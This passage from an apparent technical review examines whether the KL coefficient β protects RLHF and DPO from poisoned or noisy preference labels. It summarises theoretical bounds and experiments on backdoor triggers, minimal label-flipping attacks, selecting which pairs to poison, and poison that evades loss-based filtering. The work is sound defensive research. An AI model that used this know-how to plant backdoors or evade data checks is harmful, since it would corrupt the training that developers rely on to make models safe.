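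| Result | What the data must cover | Loss grows as | β in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Every direction of feature space | Nearly ε | No |
| Mandal and colleagues | Feature differences between the target and a comparison policy | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | No |
| Mandal and colleagues | The target policy's average features, under a different measure | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | No |
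| Zhou and colleagues, RLHF | Every direction of feature space | ε | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, RLHF | Feature differences between the target and a comparison policy | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, DPO | All policies in the class | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | Yes |

Cutting the contamination rate ε from 1% to 0.01% reduces the bound a hundredfold if it grows as ε, tenfold if it grows as $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and only about threefold if it grows as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. The best rates need the strongest coverage, which is hard to get with many features. The first result of Mandal and colleagues requires the coverage constant to be at least 5ε. With 4,096-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1, ε can therefore be at most about 0.02%, or two pairs in 10,000.

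All these bounds also contain a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. When a reward gap is large, nearly all labels agree, so they give little information about its size. Zhou and colleagues found that the original proof by Mandal and colleagues had wrongly omitted this factor under full coverage. The July 2026 revision includes an exponential factor for that case.

DPO needs broader coverage because it has no pessimism to keep it away from responses that the data do not cover. For DPO, Zhou and colleagues bound the corruption part of the loss by a constant times

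$$\sqrt{\kappa_\Pi}\;\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta}\,\big(2 + e^{r_{\max}} + e^{-r_{\max}}\big)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\kappa_\Pi$, which is at least 1, measures coverage. For fixed rewards, doubling β halves the bound. But the baseline is the best policy under the KL penalty at the same β, so the bound leaves out the reward that the penalty itself costs.

With $r_{\max} = 1$, 1% contamination and β = 0.1, the expression is at least 5.1, but the rewards of any two responses can differ by at most 2. Ignoring the unspecified constant, the bound becomes informative only if β rises above about 0.25 or contamination falls below about 0.15%.

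The analysis also covers random label flips combined with an attack. Some developers might flip labels at a known rate to protect annotators' privacy and then correct for it in the loss. At a flip rate of 25%, the correction replaces the label values 1 and 0 with 1.5 and −0.5, which doubles the weight of every label. The corruption term in the bound doubles if the attacker acts after the random flips, because the planted labels get this double weight without first being weakened by the flips, but it does not double if the attacker acts before them. In experiments with GPT2-large, the later attack was also more harmful.

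### The fewest label flips

A malicious annotator can change labels but not responses. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) examine how few label flips such an attacker needs to produce a chosen reward model, and therefore a chosen policy, in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*.

With fixed features, the labels affect a linear reward model only through a weighted sum of feature differences, so any two sets of labels that give the same sum produce the same reward. If length is the only feature, flipping the label on one pair whose responses differ by 100 words has the same effect as flipping the labels on ten pairs that differ by 10 words each. An attacker can therefore flip fewer labels by choosing the pair with the larger difference.

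In general, let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose columns are the pairs' feature differences, and let $q$ be the list of changes in label probabilities under some existing attack. The cheapest equivalent attack $\zeta$ solves

$$\min_\zeta \|\zeta\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi q$$

with every label probability kept between 0 and 1. Standard linear programming can solve this. To bound the answer, Kusaka and colleagues project $q$ onto the changes that the reward model can detect. The minimum cost is at least the sum of squares of the projected changes divided by the largest of them. On synthetic data, this lower bound was within a factor of about three to four of a simple upper estimate.

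The minimum number of label flips an attack needs depends mainly on the number of features relative to the number of preference pairs. There is one constraint per feature and one possible flip per pair, so a large dataset with few features gives the attacker many equivalent attacks to choose from. Adding features while keeping the old ones can raise this minimum but never lower it. In the paper's tests on language models, rewriting an attack that flipped 5% of labels removed 20–30% of its flips on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs. It removed none on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, too few relative to its number of features.

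β affects the cost only through the target. As before, a 2-nat shift towards the bad response takes 55% of the labels at β = 0.1 and 88% at β = 1. If 27% of the clean labels already favour that response, the tenfold increase in β only about doubles the number of flips.

This lower bound guarantees a minimum amount of poisoning needed to reach a specified target exactly, but an attacker may accept an approximate result or choose a target that requires less. If training also changes the features, the minimum may be far lower, although the attacker then cannot be sure which reward model will result. The theory also treats label probabilities as continuous, whereas most pairs have a single label that is either flipped or not.

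### What each theorem bounds

Of these published bounds on harm, only the privacy bound and the DPO bound of Zhou and colleagues improve as β rises. Both compare the poisoned model with one trained on clean data at the same β, so neither can show that the benefit of raising β outweighs the resulting loss in alignment.

| Result | Quantity bounded | Role of β |
|---|---|---|
| Nika and colleagues, RLHF | Attacker's cost, from above | One term grows as β² |
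| Nika and colleagues, DPO | Attacker's cost, from above and below | Only in the upper bound |
| Zhang and colleagues, with group privacy | Change in the policy, from above | Exponent shrinks as 1/β |
| Mandal and colleagues | Loss of reward, from above | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, RLHF | Loss of reward, from above | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, DPO | Loss of reward against the best policy at the same β, from above | Shrinks as 1/β |
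| Kusaka and colleagues | Attacker's cost, from above and below | Only through the target reward |

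## Experiments with deliberately poisoned preferences

Formal guarantees are too loose to show whether a larger β protects a real language model, so researchers have to test this by contaminating preference data themselves. In the most direct test, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*) put a backdoor into preference data, trained a model on the data with DPO at different values of β, and found that a lower β made the backdoor more effective.

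### The direct test of β

The model was Llama 2 7B, and the data were 42,537 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. In 4% or 5% of the pairs (about 1,700 or 2,100), the researchers added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful response was marked as preferred. They compared the trained model's answers to 200 test prompts with and without the trigger. The poison score is the difference between the scores that a reward model trained on clean data gave the two sets of answers. GPT-4 also rated how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. On both measures, the damage grew as β fell. It also grew with the number of passes through the data (epochs).

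Pathmanathan and colleagues explain that poisoning does more damage at low β because the model is free to move further from its starting point. This result also fits the theory of training dynamics, because they used RMSprop, which largely removes the early regime in which a larger β does more damage. Plain gradient descent might have given the opposite result over part of the range.

The result is weak evidence that raising β is a good defence, because a policy frozen at a clean reference would also have a poison score of zero. The researchers did not report how helpful the model was at each β, or how much harmlessness it had learned on ordinary prompts, so a higher β may have weakened the safety training as much as the backdoor. Training for fewer epochs also lowered the poison score, and comparing the two remedies fairly would require measuring how much of the clean training each one loses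 for the same reduction. The β comparison also covers only one model and one kind of attack.

### Selected pairs and attacks without a trigger

The group's other experiments kept β at 0.1 and varied the attack. An attacker who can train a model on the clean data can find the pairs that the model learned most strongly and poison only those. The table gives GPT-4's harm ratings for Llama 2 7B with the backdoor. With 0.1% of pairs poisoned at random, the ratings stayed near 2.

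| Poisoned share | Random pairs, 2 epochs | Random pairs, 5 epochs | Selected pairs, 2 epochs | Selected pairs, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

After five epochs, poisoning a selected 0.5% of pairs (212) did as much damage as poisoning a random 4%. The paper's headline claim that 0.5% is enough to poison DPO is based on this result. The claim holds less well for the other two models. On Mistral 7B, the selected 0.5% produced a poison score of 1.62, against 3.01 for the random 4%. On Gemma 7B, the scores were 2.49 and 5.25.

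DPO's weighting of pairs cannot explain an eightfold reduction in the number of flipped pairs needed. A flipped pair has a weight of one half when the model is neutral between the two responses and never more than 1, so selecting pairs with a large implicit reward gap can at most double their weight. A likelier explanation is that many random flips have little effect. Yeh and colleagues found that many of the harmlessness labels are doubtful, and flipping a doubtful label teaches the model little about harm. The selected pairs are probably ones in which one response is clearly more harmful.

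As with any consistent backdoor, a larger β could at best delay either version. Planting fewer pairs also delays the backdoor, which may be why the selected 0.5% had almost no effect after two epochs but a large effect after five.

Attacks without a trigger were much harder. On Mistral 7B, the attacker had to flip about 25% of the pairs even when choosing which ones to flip, and this had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Random flips at 50% leave no information in the labels, so the optimal policy is the reference policy for any β, and the attack simply cancels the safety training.

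This makes the poison score misleading as a test of β. Without a trigger, the score compares the poisoned model with a cleanly trained one. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses, a model trained with half its labels flipped gives the good response half the time at any β. Raising β from 1 to 10 cuts its shortfall against the clean model from 23 percentage points to 2.5, but only because the clean model gets worse. Selected flips may reverse the labels on the clearest cases, which can leave the model worse than it was before training. A larger β would limit that harm.

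The conference version of *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025) also reports attempts to filter out the poison, and concludes that the attacks can evade existing methods for detecting anomalous data. In one test on Mistral 7B with 5% of the data poisoned, removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs, whereas removing the 10% with the *lowest* loss caught about 60% of them. A model can easily fit a consistent backdoor, so poisoned pairs need not have high loss. This is a problem for defences that drop the pairs the model fits worst, such as that of Mandal and colleagues.

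### Attacks on pipelines with a reward model

When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned a random 10% of preference pairs and trained with β = 0.1, PPO and DPO models showed similar damage. DPO therefore does not seem unusually vulnerable to random poisoning.

Three earlier studies attacked pipelines with a separate reward model. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) planted a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers on any topic. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a method called RankPoison to flip labels so that a model would write longer answers. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added preference pairs that favoured positive or negative mentions of a chosen company or group. None compared different KL coefficients.

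| Study | Training | Poisoned share | Result | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO, one epoch | 5% | Harmful answers when the trigger is present | Tuned to avoid degenerate text, value not given |
| Wang and colleagues | PPO, one epoch | 5% | Longer answers than the clean model's on 73% of prompts | Default of the Safe-RLHF code |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Three rounds of best-of-32 | 1% or 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded | No KL penalty |

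Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model was far easier to poison than the policy. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs cut the 7B reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to 42.5%, and left its accuracy on ordinary prompts unchanged. At 4%, accuracy with the trigger fell to 30%, but the backdoor did not survive one epoch of PPO. At 5%, the backdoor survived in both the 7B and the 13B model.

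Another result suggests that this gap may have more to do with the length of training than with the KL penalty. With two epochs of PPO, poisoning 3% of the data was enough for the attack to succeed. If the policy had already reached a balance between reward and the KL penalty after one epoch, a second would have changed little. The policy also has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reinforce it, and the attacker can't control what the policy produces. The attack does make triggered prompts available during PPO, because the experiment reused the reward model's prompts, including the poisoned ones.

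When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the reward model, selecting the pairs with the largest difference in harm worked little better than selecting pairs at random. Selection gave Pathmanathan and colleagues a larger advantage against DPO, and they suspect that training in two stages makes RLHF more robust to efficient attacks. The evidence is indirect, because the two groups used different rules for selecting pairs and trained for different lengths of time.

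RankPoison shows that poisoned labels may change a policy's behaviour without moving it far from the reference policy. Flipping 5% of the labels raised the average answer from 63 to 86 tokens, with only a small rise in harmful answers, from 7.4% to 9.9%. The reference policy already gives long answers fairly often, so a KL penalty does little to discourage them. In another test, Wang and colleagues flipped the same share of labels to favour exclamation marks, whose frequency rose from 1.7% to 76%. If the reference policy also has a rate of 1.7%, a policy can make that change with a KL divergence of only 2.6 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.26 units of reward, which a modest error in the reward model could outweigh.

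Training length also mattered here, since the attack grew stronger with more epochs of PPO. The answers became less harmful at the same time, so a developer who monitored only safety would have seen an improvement. Filtering worked poorly because dropping the 5% of pairs with the highest loss reduced the share of longer answers only from 73% to 65% and raised the rate of harmful answers to 12%.

Best-of-Venom has no β to vary, but its results bear on the argument that a KL penalty protects best against behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers. The number of samples limits each round, because picking the best of 32 can make an answer at most 32 times as likely. The attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model already mentioned the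 target in the wanted way in more than 5.3% of its answers. The chance that 32 independent samples include at least one such answer is 82% at that rate, compared with 3% at a rate of 0.1%.

The limit applies to each round separately, and each round starts from the previous round's model, so over three rounds an answer could in principle become about 33,000 times as likely. For positive mentions, the final models produced the content the attacker wanted on at least 95% of prompts in 10 of the 12 attacks.

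The attackers had also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data, which contaminated the model that would normally serve as the reference policy. A KL penalty would have kept the policy close to that contaminated model. Baumgärtner and colleagues propose using separate sources for the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data. When they used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned model's answers, few of the selected answers contained the planted mentions unless most of the candidates did.

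### Differences between models, doses and losses

An effect of β measured on one model may not carry over to others. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma et al., 2025) used DPO to train 22 models on poisoned data. In one attack, 3% of the preference pairs taught a model to mention a company or political topic whenever a trigger appeared. The average increase in such mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. The wording of the trigger mattered as much. For Llama-3-8B and one target, the increase ranged from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers.

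The researchers also varied the poisoned share $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and fitted the frequency $f$ of the planted mentions with a log-linear formula. For Llama-3-8B and the target "Tesla", they obtained

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

Each extra percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. By Fu and colleagues' formula, 0.1% of poison makes the mentions only 15% more frequent than none, which seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount can change a model substantially. The formula must also fail for larger amounts, because for the same model and the target "Trump", the fitted frequency passes 100% when only 2.7% of the data is poisoned.

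The single-pair equation for DPO under plain gradient descent may explain the log-linear pattern. If a share $r$ of the data consists of identical planted pairs, their margin $m$ is about $\beta kTr/2$ while $\beta m$ is small (with $k$ and $T$ as before). The log-odds of the planted behaviour then rise in proportion to $r$, as does the logarithm of its frequency if the behaviour is rare. Later in training, the margin grows only with the logarithm of $r$. At β = 0.1, the early approximation holds up to a margin of about 5 nats, which is enough to make a behaviour almost 150 times as common.

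On this reading, the models in PoisonBench were still at an early stage when training ended after one epoch, and at that stage a larger β gives no protection, even under AdamW, which Fu and colleagues used. The finding that a lower β is more dangerous may therefore depend on training for several epochs. Confirming this would require an experiment that varies β and the number of epochs together.

PoisonBench compared training methods by varying the loss, not β. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF with a backdoor meant to make its answers less helpful or less harmless. The first column of numbers gives the drop in quality caused by the attack, averaged over the two goals. The second gives the paper's stealth score, which is 100 if the poisoned model scores the same as a clean one without the trigger.

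| Loss | Attack success | Stealth score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 93.5 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 88.4 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 95.1 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 95.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 95.4 |

IPO was the most resistant, as expected from its finite target for the margin. But it also had the lowest stealth score, meaning that poisoning changed its behaviour on ordinary prompts the most. Part of its advantage could come from learning less overall. Robust DPO (rDPO), a variant that corrects for random label flips, did barely better than ordinary DPO. Its correction assumes that errors are random, but the errors here all served one purpose.

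### A KL penalty on benign data

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives on unpoisoned data, including supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty. They trained models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then looked for side effects.

As Llama-3.1-8B trained for longer on GSM8K, ordinary fine-tuning made it more likely to endorse statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The KL penalty seemed to prevent almost all of this change. Averaged over all training lengths on GSM8K, jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% without it. The 11.5% rate was the highest of the six objectives. On the other three datasets, the penalty changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Vennemeyer and colleagues nevertheless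 describe the penalty as slowing the growth of this vulnerability.

The study used a single KL coefficient, 0.001, so it does not show the effect of raising the coefficient. At that value, a divergence of 10 nats adds only 0.01 to the loss, which leaves it uncertain how much of the stability came from the penalty. Benign data are also an easier case than poisoned data, because the personality changes were a by-product of learning mathematics and a penalty could suppress them without opposing anything the training examples rewarded. Poisoned preference labels reward the harmful behaviour directly, so the penalty has to work against the training signal.

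## Experiments with noisy labels and poor responses

Most errors in preference data are accidental. Annotators misjudge pairs without favouring any particular behaviour, and sometimes the responses are poor. In the experiments on such errors, a stronger KL penalty did little to counter wrong labels, and a smaller β worked better when the reference policy was weak.

### Stronger penalties against wrong labels

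Gao and colleagues varied both the label noise and β. They needed pairs with known correct labels, so they treated the labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct. A 770-million-parameter T5 model generated eight responses to each prompt, and the reward model labeled them in four pairs. The researchers then corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels by flipping them at random, by flipping them with a probability that depended on the gap between the two rewards, or by adding Gaussian noise to each reward before comparing them. After DPO training at β = 0.5, they counted how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the reference policy's.

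Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat the reference policy more than half the time in both summarisation and dialogue.

At 50% noise, the policy won less than half the time. With unlimited data, random flips at that rate would leave the policy at the reference and the win rate at 50%. The lower win rate suggests that the model had fitted random errors in individual labels. A larger β did not reduce the damage from noise, although a KL penalty might be expected to limit this kind of error. In summarisation with random or gap-dependent flips, a larger β made the results worse. More dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training, also hurt. This is likely because these flips already weaken the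 learned preferences much as a larger β would, so a stronger penalty weakens them further.

This is the most direct evidence on how β affects robustness to unintentional errors in preference data, but it covers only one small model and one training method. The win rate also measures how often an answer is better, not by how much, so a rare but serious harm would barely change it.

At equal noise rates, random flips, gap-dependent flips and Gaussian noise did similar damage, which is a little surprising because gap-dependent flips mostly affect pairs that are nearly tied. When Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the reward model was confident, results improved for gap-dependent and Gaussian noise, even at a threshold that removed over half the data. Filtering did not help with random flips, which affect clear and close pairs alike. The filter used the same reward model that defined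 the correct labels, and a real project has no such model.

### Close pairs and clear pairs

The best β also depends on how much the two responses in a pair differ in quality. *β-DPO* (2024), which proposes adjusting β during training, compares two versions of HH-RLHF. The "low gap" version uses the original pairs, which are often similar in quality. In the "high gap" version, a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B model wrote all the rejected responses. GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers against the preferred answers in the dataset.

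For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on low-gap pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. On high-gap pairs, a larger β tended to help. The paper explains that low-gap pairs carry more information, whereas high-gap pairs are easier to overfit. The high-gap pairs may be especially easy to overfit because one model wrote every rejected response. DPO can fit all those labels by learning to recognise that model's style, which lets the margin grow without limit, though more slowly at a larger β.

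Neither dataset contained deliberately flipped labels. However, annotators are most likely to err on close pairs, and a small β worked best on them, which is consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues.

The proposed method sets β separately for each batch of training pairs:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]\beta_0$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average implicit reward gap, $\beta_0\Delta$, and $M_0$ is a running average of that gap. The constant α sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\beta_0$ is usually 0.1. With α = 0.6, a batch whose average gap is 0.5 above the running average gets a β of 0.13, and one 0.5 below it gets 0.07. Because $M_0$ follows the data, β should stay near 0.1 on average, so the method's success is little evidence of whether a larger or smaller fixed β would be better.

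On a mixture with 40% high-gap pairs, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 29.2%. Setting β per batch raised it to 34.9%, but setting β separately for each pair lowered it to 16.8%, apparently because outliers received extreme values of β.

The method also filters outliers by sampling 80% of each batch. The sampling weights follow a bell curve centred on the average gap, so a pair two standard deviations away gets 13.5% of the weight of a pair at the average. This tends to remove pairs with very large positive gaps, from which the model has little left to learn, and pairs with very negative gaps, which may be mislabelled. The table gives win rates on HH-RLHF.

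| Model | DPO | β per batch only | Filtering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 26.2% | 27.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 51.5% | 55.2% | 53.4% | 57.1% |

Filtering helped the smaller model more, and adjusting β helped the larger one more. The improvements of over 10% that *β-DPO* reports are relative, and amount to four to six percentage points in absolute terms.

In another comparison, removing the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients worked better than removing the 20% with the smallest. Honest mistakes tend to contradict what the model has learned from correct pairs, so they tend to have large gradients. The same filter could raise the share of backdoor pairs in the remaining data, because those pairs tended to have low loss in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments.

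### When the reference policy is the problem

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, distinguish poor responses ("pointwise noise") from flipped labels ("pairwise noise"). They argue that DPO is already robust to poor responses and that β should be *smaller* when there is more of this noise, which seems to contradict the case for a strong penalty.

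Their argument borrows from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on every data distribution within some radius of the observed one. They describe RLHF as a search within a radius η of the reference policy, and relate the radius to β by

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{2\eta}}$$

where the numerator is the variance of the reward under the reference policy. For a small radius, this follows from the exact optimum, whose KL divergence from the reference policy is then about $\mathrm{Var}[r]/(2\beta^2)$. Setting that equal to η and solving for β gives the formula. Quadrupling the radius halves β.

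The word "robust" has an unusual meaning here. Standard distributionally robust optimisation optimises for the worst distribution within a given radius, whereas RLHF looks for the policy with the highest reward. A larger radius therefore gives the policy more freedom to move away from an unreliable reference. Brekelmans and colleagues also interpret the KL penalty as a form of robustness, but in their account it protects against errors in the reward, and the protection grows with β. The two interpretations are compatible because one concerns errors in the reference and the other concerns errors in the reward.

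Wu and colleagues tested their claim by degrading the data for supervised fine-tuning, which produces the reference policy, while leaving the preference pairs unchanged. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. When all the fine-tuning text came from the untuned GPT-2-large, β = 0.01 gave better results than β = 0.1. On HH-RLHF, they replaced some of the preferred responses in the fine-tuning data with rejected ones, and the best β fell as they replaced more.

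A two-response example shows why a bad reference policy and bad labels call for opposite changes to β. Suppose the true reward gap is 1 and the learned gap is either 1 or −1. The table gives the optimal policy's probability of choosing the good response.

| Reference policy's probability | Labels | β = 0.2 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Correct | 99.9% | 93.7% |
| 90% | Reversed | 5.7% | 84.5% |
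| 10% | Correct | 94.3% | 15.5% |
| 10% | Reversed | 0.07% | 6.3% |

A large β preserves most of a good reference policy's behaviour when the labels are reversed, but it also preserves a bad reference policy's behaviour when the labels are correct. If both the reference policy and the labels are bad, neither a large nor a small β produces a good model.

That last case can easily arise in practice. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their dialogue model on the preferred responses from the preference dataset, which is a common way to build a reference policy. With this approach, a label that is wrong before fine-tuning contaminates both the reference policy and the preference training.

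The experiments also do not test preference pairs in which both responses are bad. They support lowering β when the reference policy is poor, but do not show what to do when the preference data contains poor responses.

### A second coefficient for flipped labels

Wu and colleagues flipped the labels on 40% of the film-review pairs and found that DPO could not match its clean-data performance even with a smaller β. With unlimited data, a smaller β could offset much of the loss in preference signal that random flips cause, so this result suggests that the model was also fitting individual wrong labels.

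Their solution, Dr. DPO, keeps β and adds a second coefficient, β′, that controls how much to trust each pair. If $h = \log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is a pair's log-likelihood under DPO, the new loss is

$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(h/\beta')\big]$$

averaged over the dataset. In the gradient, this multiplies each pair's usual weight by a factor proportional to $\exp(h/\beta')$. At the default β′ = 1, the factor is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the label. A smaller β′ discounts implausible labels more heavily, and a very large one brings back ordinary DPO.

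In the paper's example, a correct pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped pair has −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, their factors are about 2 and 0, so the flipped pair has almost no effect. At β′ = 1, the factors are 1.4 and 0.6, but the reweighting is still substantial for pairs that strongly contradict the model. In the earlier comparison at β = 0.1, a flipped pair on which the model favoured the right response by 20 nats had 1.8 times the weight of a neutral pair in DPO's gradient. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 reduces this ratio to 0.42.

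The factors give more weight to the pairs that the model already fits best, although Wu and colleagues describe this as optimising for the worst case. A true worst-case method would give more weight to the pairs with the highest loss, which would include many with flipped labels. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies distributional robustness to uncertain preferences, but for a different problem, in which the people who supplied the labels differ from those the model will serve.

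The table shows results for Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, all at β = 0.1. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks the same way as the human label. The win rate is the share of the model's answers that GPT-4 rates above the preferred answer in the dataset.

| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
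| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every noise level tested. Its win rate was higher with 40% of labels flipped than with none flipped, even though its accuracy fell by more than 7 points, so win rate is a poor measure of the damage from noise. At 40% flips, Dr. DPO's KL divergence from the reference policy was 7.96, compared with 8.32 for DPO. Its advantage therefore did not come from moving further from the reference policy, and a stronger effective KL penalty is also an unlikely explanation because the two divergences are so similar.

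β and β′ seem to serve different purposes. When the researchers varied β on HH-RLHF with flipped labels, Dr. DPO outperformed DPO at every value tested, and the best β′ fell as the noise increased. However, every margin is zero at the start of training, so all pairs begin with equal factors. The method therefore depends on the model learning enough from correct pairs to make the flipped ones implausible. Pairs containing a consistent backdoor could receive high factors instead.

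### How much noise enough data can absorb

Im and Li prove that DPO and related losses can tolerate random flips at rates close to 50% if the data are plentiful and well separated. Their theory represents prompts as points on a sphere, in two clusters with opposite correct preferences. If $c$ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated, the error rate on new prompts stays near zero for flip rates up to

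$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+c}{c}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of training pairs. Flips at rate ε shrink the average difference between the two labelled groups by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, but do not change its direction. More data makes that direction easier to find. The required number of pairs grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so by this rule tolerating 40% flips takes 16 times as many pairs as tolerating 10%, and 45% takes 64 times as many.

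β appears only in the length of training that the theorem covers, which is at most

$$t \le \frac{\sin(\delta)\,\tau}{4\beta^2 D}$$

Here τ is the inverse of the learning rate, $D$ is the largest curvature of the loss (1/4 for DPO), and δ limits how far the boundary between the two preferences can turn from its initial direction. The initial direction averages over all the labels and is the same for every β. The boundary turns later because pairs that the model fits poorly gain relative weight.

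Doubling β cuts the training time that the guarantee covers to a quarter. The implicit reward margin, βΔ, grows at a rate proportional to β², so it reaches about the same size by the end of the covered period whatever β is. The longer period at smaller β therefore does not mean that a smaller β tolerates more noise. The log-ratio margin Δ at the end of the period is proportional to 1/β, so a smaller β allows the policy to move further from the reference before the guarantee runs out, but only after longer training.

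The theorem's constants make it unusable as a guarantee for real datasets. If the cluster centres are an angle of $2\varphi$ apart, the formal version requires both $\cos\varphi < 1/5$ and $\tan\varphi \le \sqrt{\log N}$. Both can hold only if the centres are more than 157 degrees apart and the dataset has more than 26 billion pairs.

The experiments follow the predicted trend on much smaller datasets. Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements about two behaviours, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The behaviours were a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents that cannot communicate. The distance between the average representations of the two kinds of statement was 5.1 for the first behaviour and 18.3 for the second. Accuracy stayed high up to a larger noise rate for the better-separated behaviour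 under all three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC.

Separation also depends on the model. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separated the statements best and was the most robust, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B did worst on both. All these runs used β = 0.1, so they show that the data and the model affect noise tolerance, but not whether β does.

### Wrong answer keys for reasoning models

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how a KL penalty changes noise tolerance in reasoning models. The models are trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and a program compares each answer with an answer key. The noise consists of wrong entries in the key, not wrong preference labels.

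A wrong entry does active harm only if the model sometimes produces that same wrong answer, because training can then reward it. If the model never produces it, every attempt gets the same reward and the problem teaches nothing. The theory concerns the active kind, and asks whether training on correctly marked problems can still make the right answers more likely on the mismarked ones. Without a KL penalty, it can if the share of mismarked problems is below

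$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{G_n + \gamma G_c}$$

$G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average strengths of the training signal from correctly marked and mismarked problems. The coefficient γ measures how much learning the right answer to one problem helps with another. With a KL penalty, the paper gives the critical share as

$$\rho_c^{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\gamma G_c - \beta\Delta_{\text{ref}}}{G_n + \gamma G_c}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ref}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{right answer})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{wrong key answer})}$$

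By this formula, the penalty lowers tolerance whenever the reference policy favours the right answer. If γ = 0.5, $G_c = G_n = 1$ and the right answer is initially 7.4 times as likely ($\Delta_{\text{ref}} = 2$), a β of 0.1 reduces the critical share from 33% to 20%. The theorem also assumes that the model favours the right answer at the start, when it is normally identical to the reference policy. If the two are identical, any KL penalty lowers tolerance under this formula.

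This result comes from a questionable step in the proof, which treats the pull of the penalty as a constant, $-\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. The pull should depend on how far the policy has moved, and be zero when the policy equals the reference. If $L$ is the current log-ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's, a simple correction is

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \gamma(1-\rho)G_c - \rho G_n - \beta(L - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

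where ρ is the share of mismarked problems. The penalty then leaves the initial direction of learning unchanged, so it does not shift the critical share. Above that share it *helps*, because it stops the decline at a finite point. With the same numbers and half the problems mismarked, $L$ settles at $2 - 0.25/\beta$. At β = 0.2, the right answer remains about twice as likely as the wrong one, whereas at β = 0.001 it almost disappears. Below the critical share, the penalty limits improvement in the same way.

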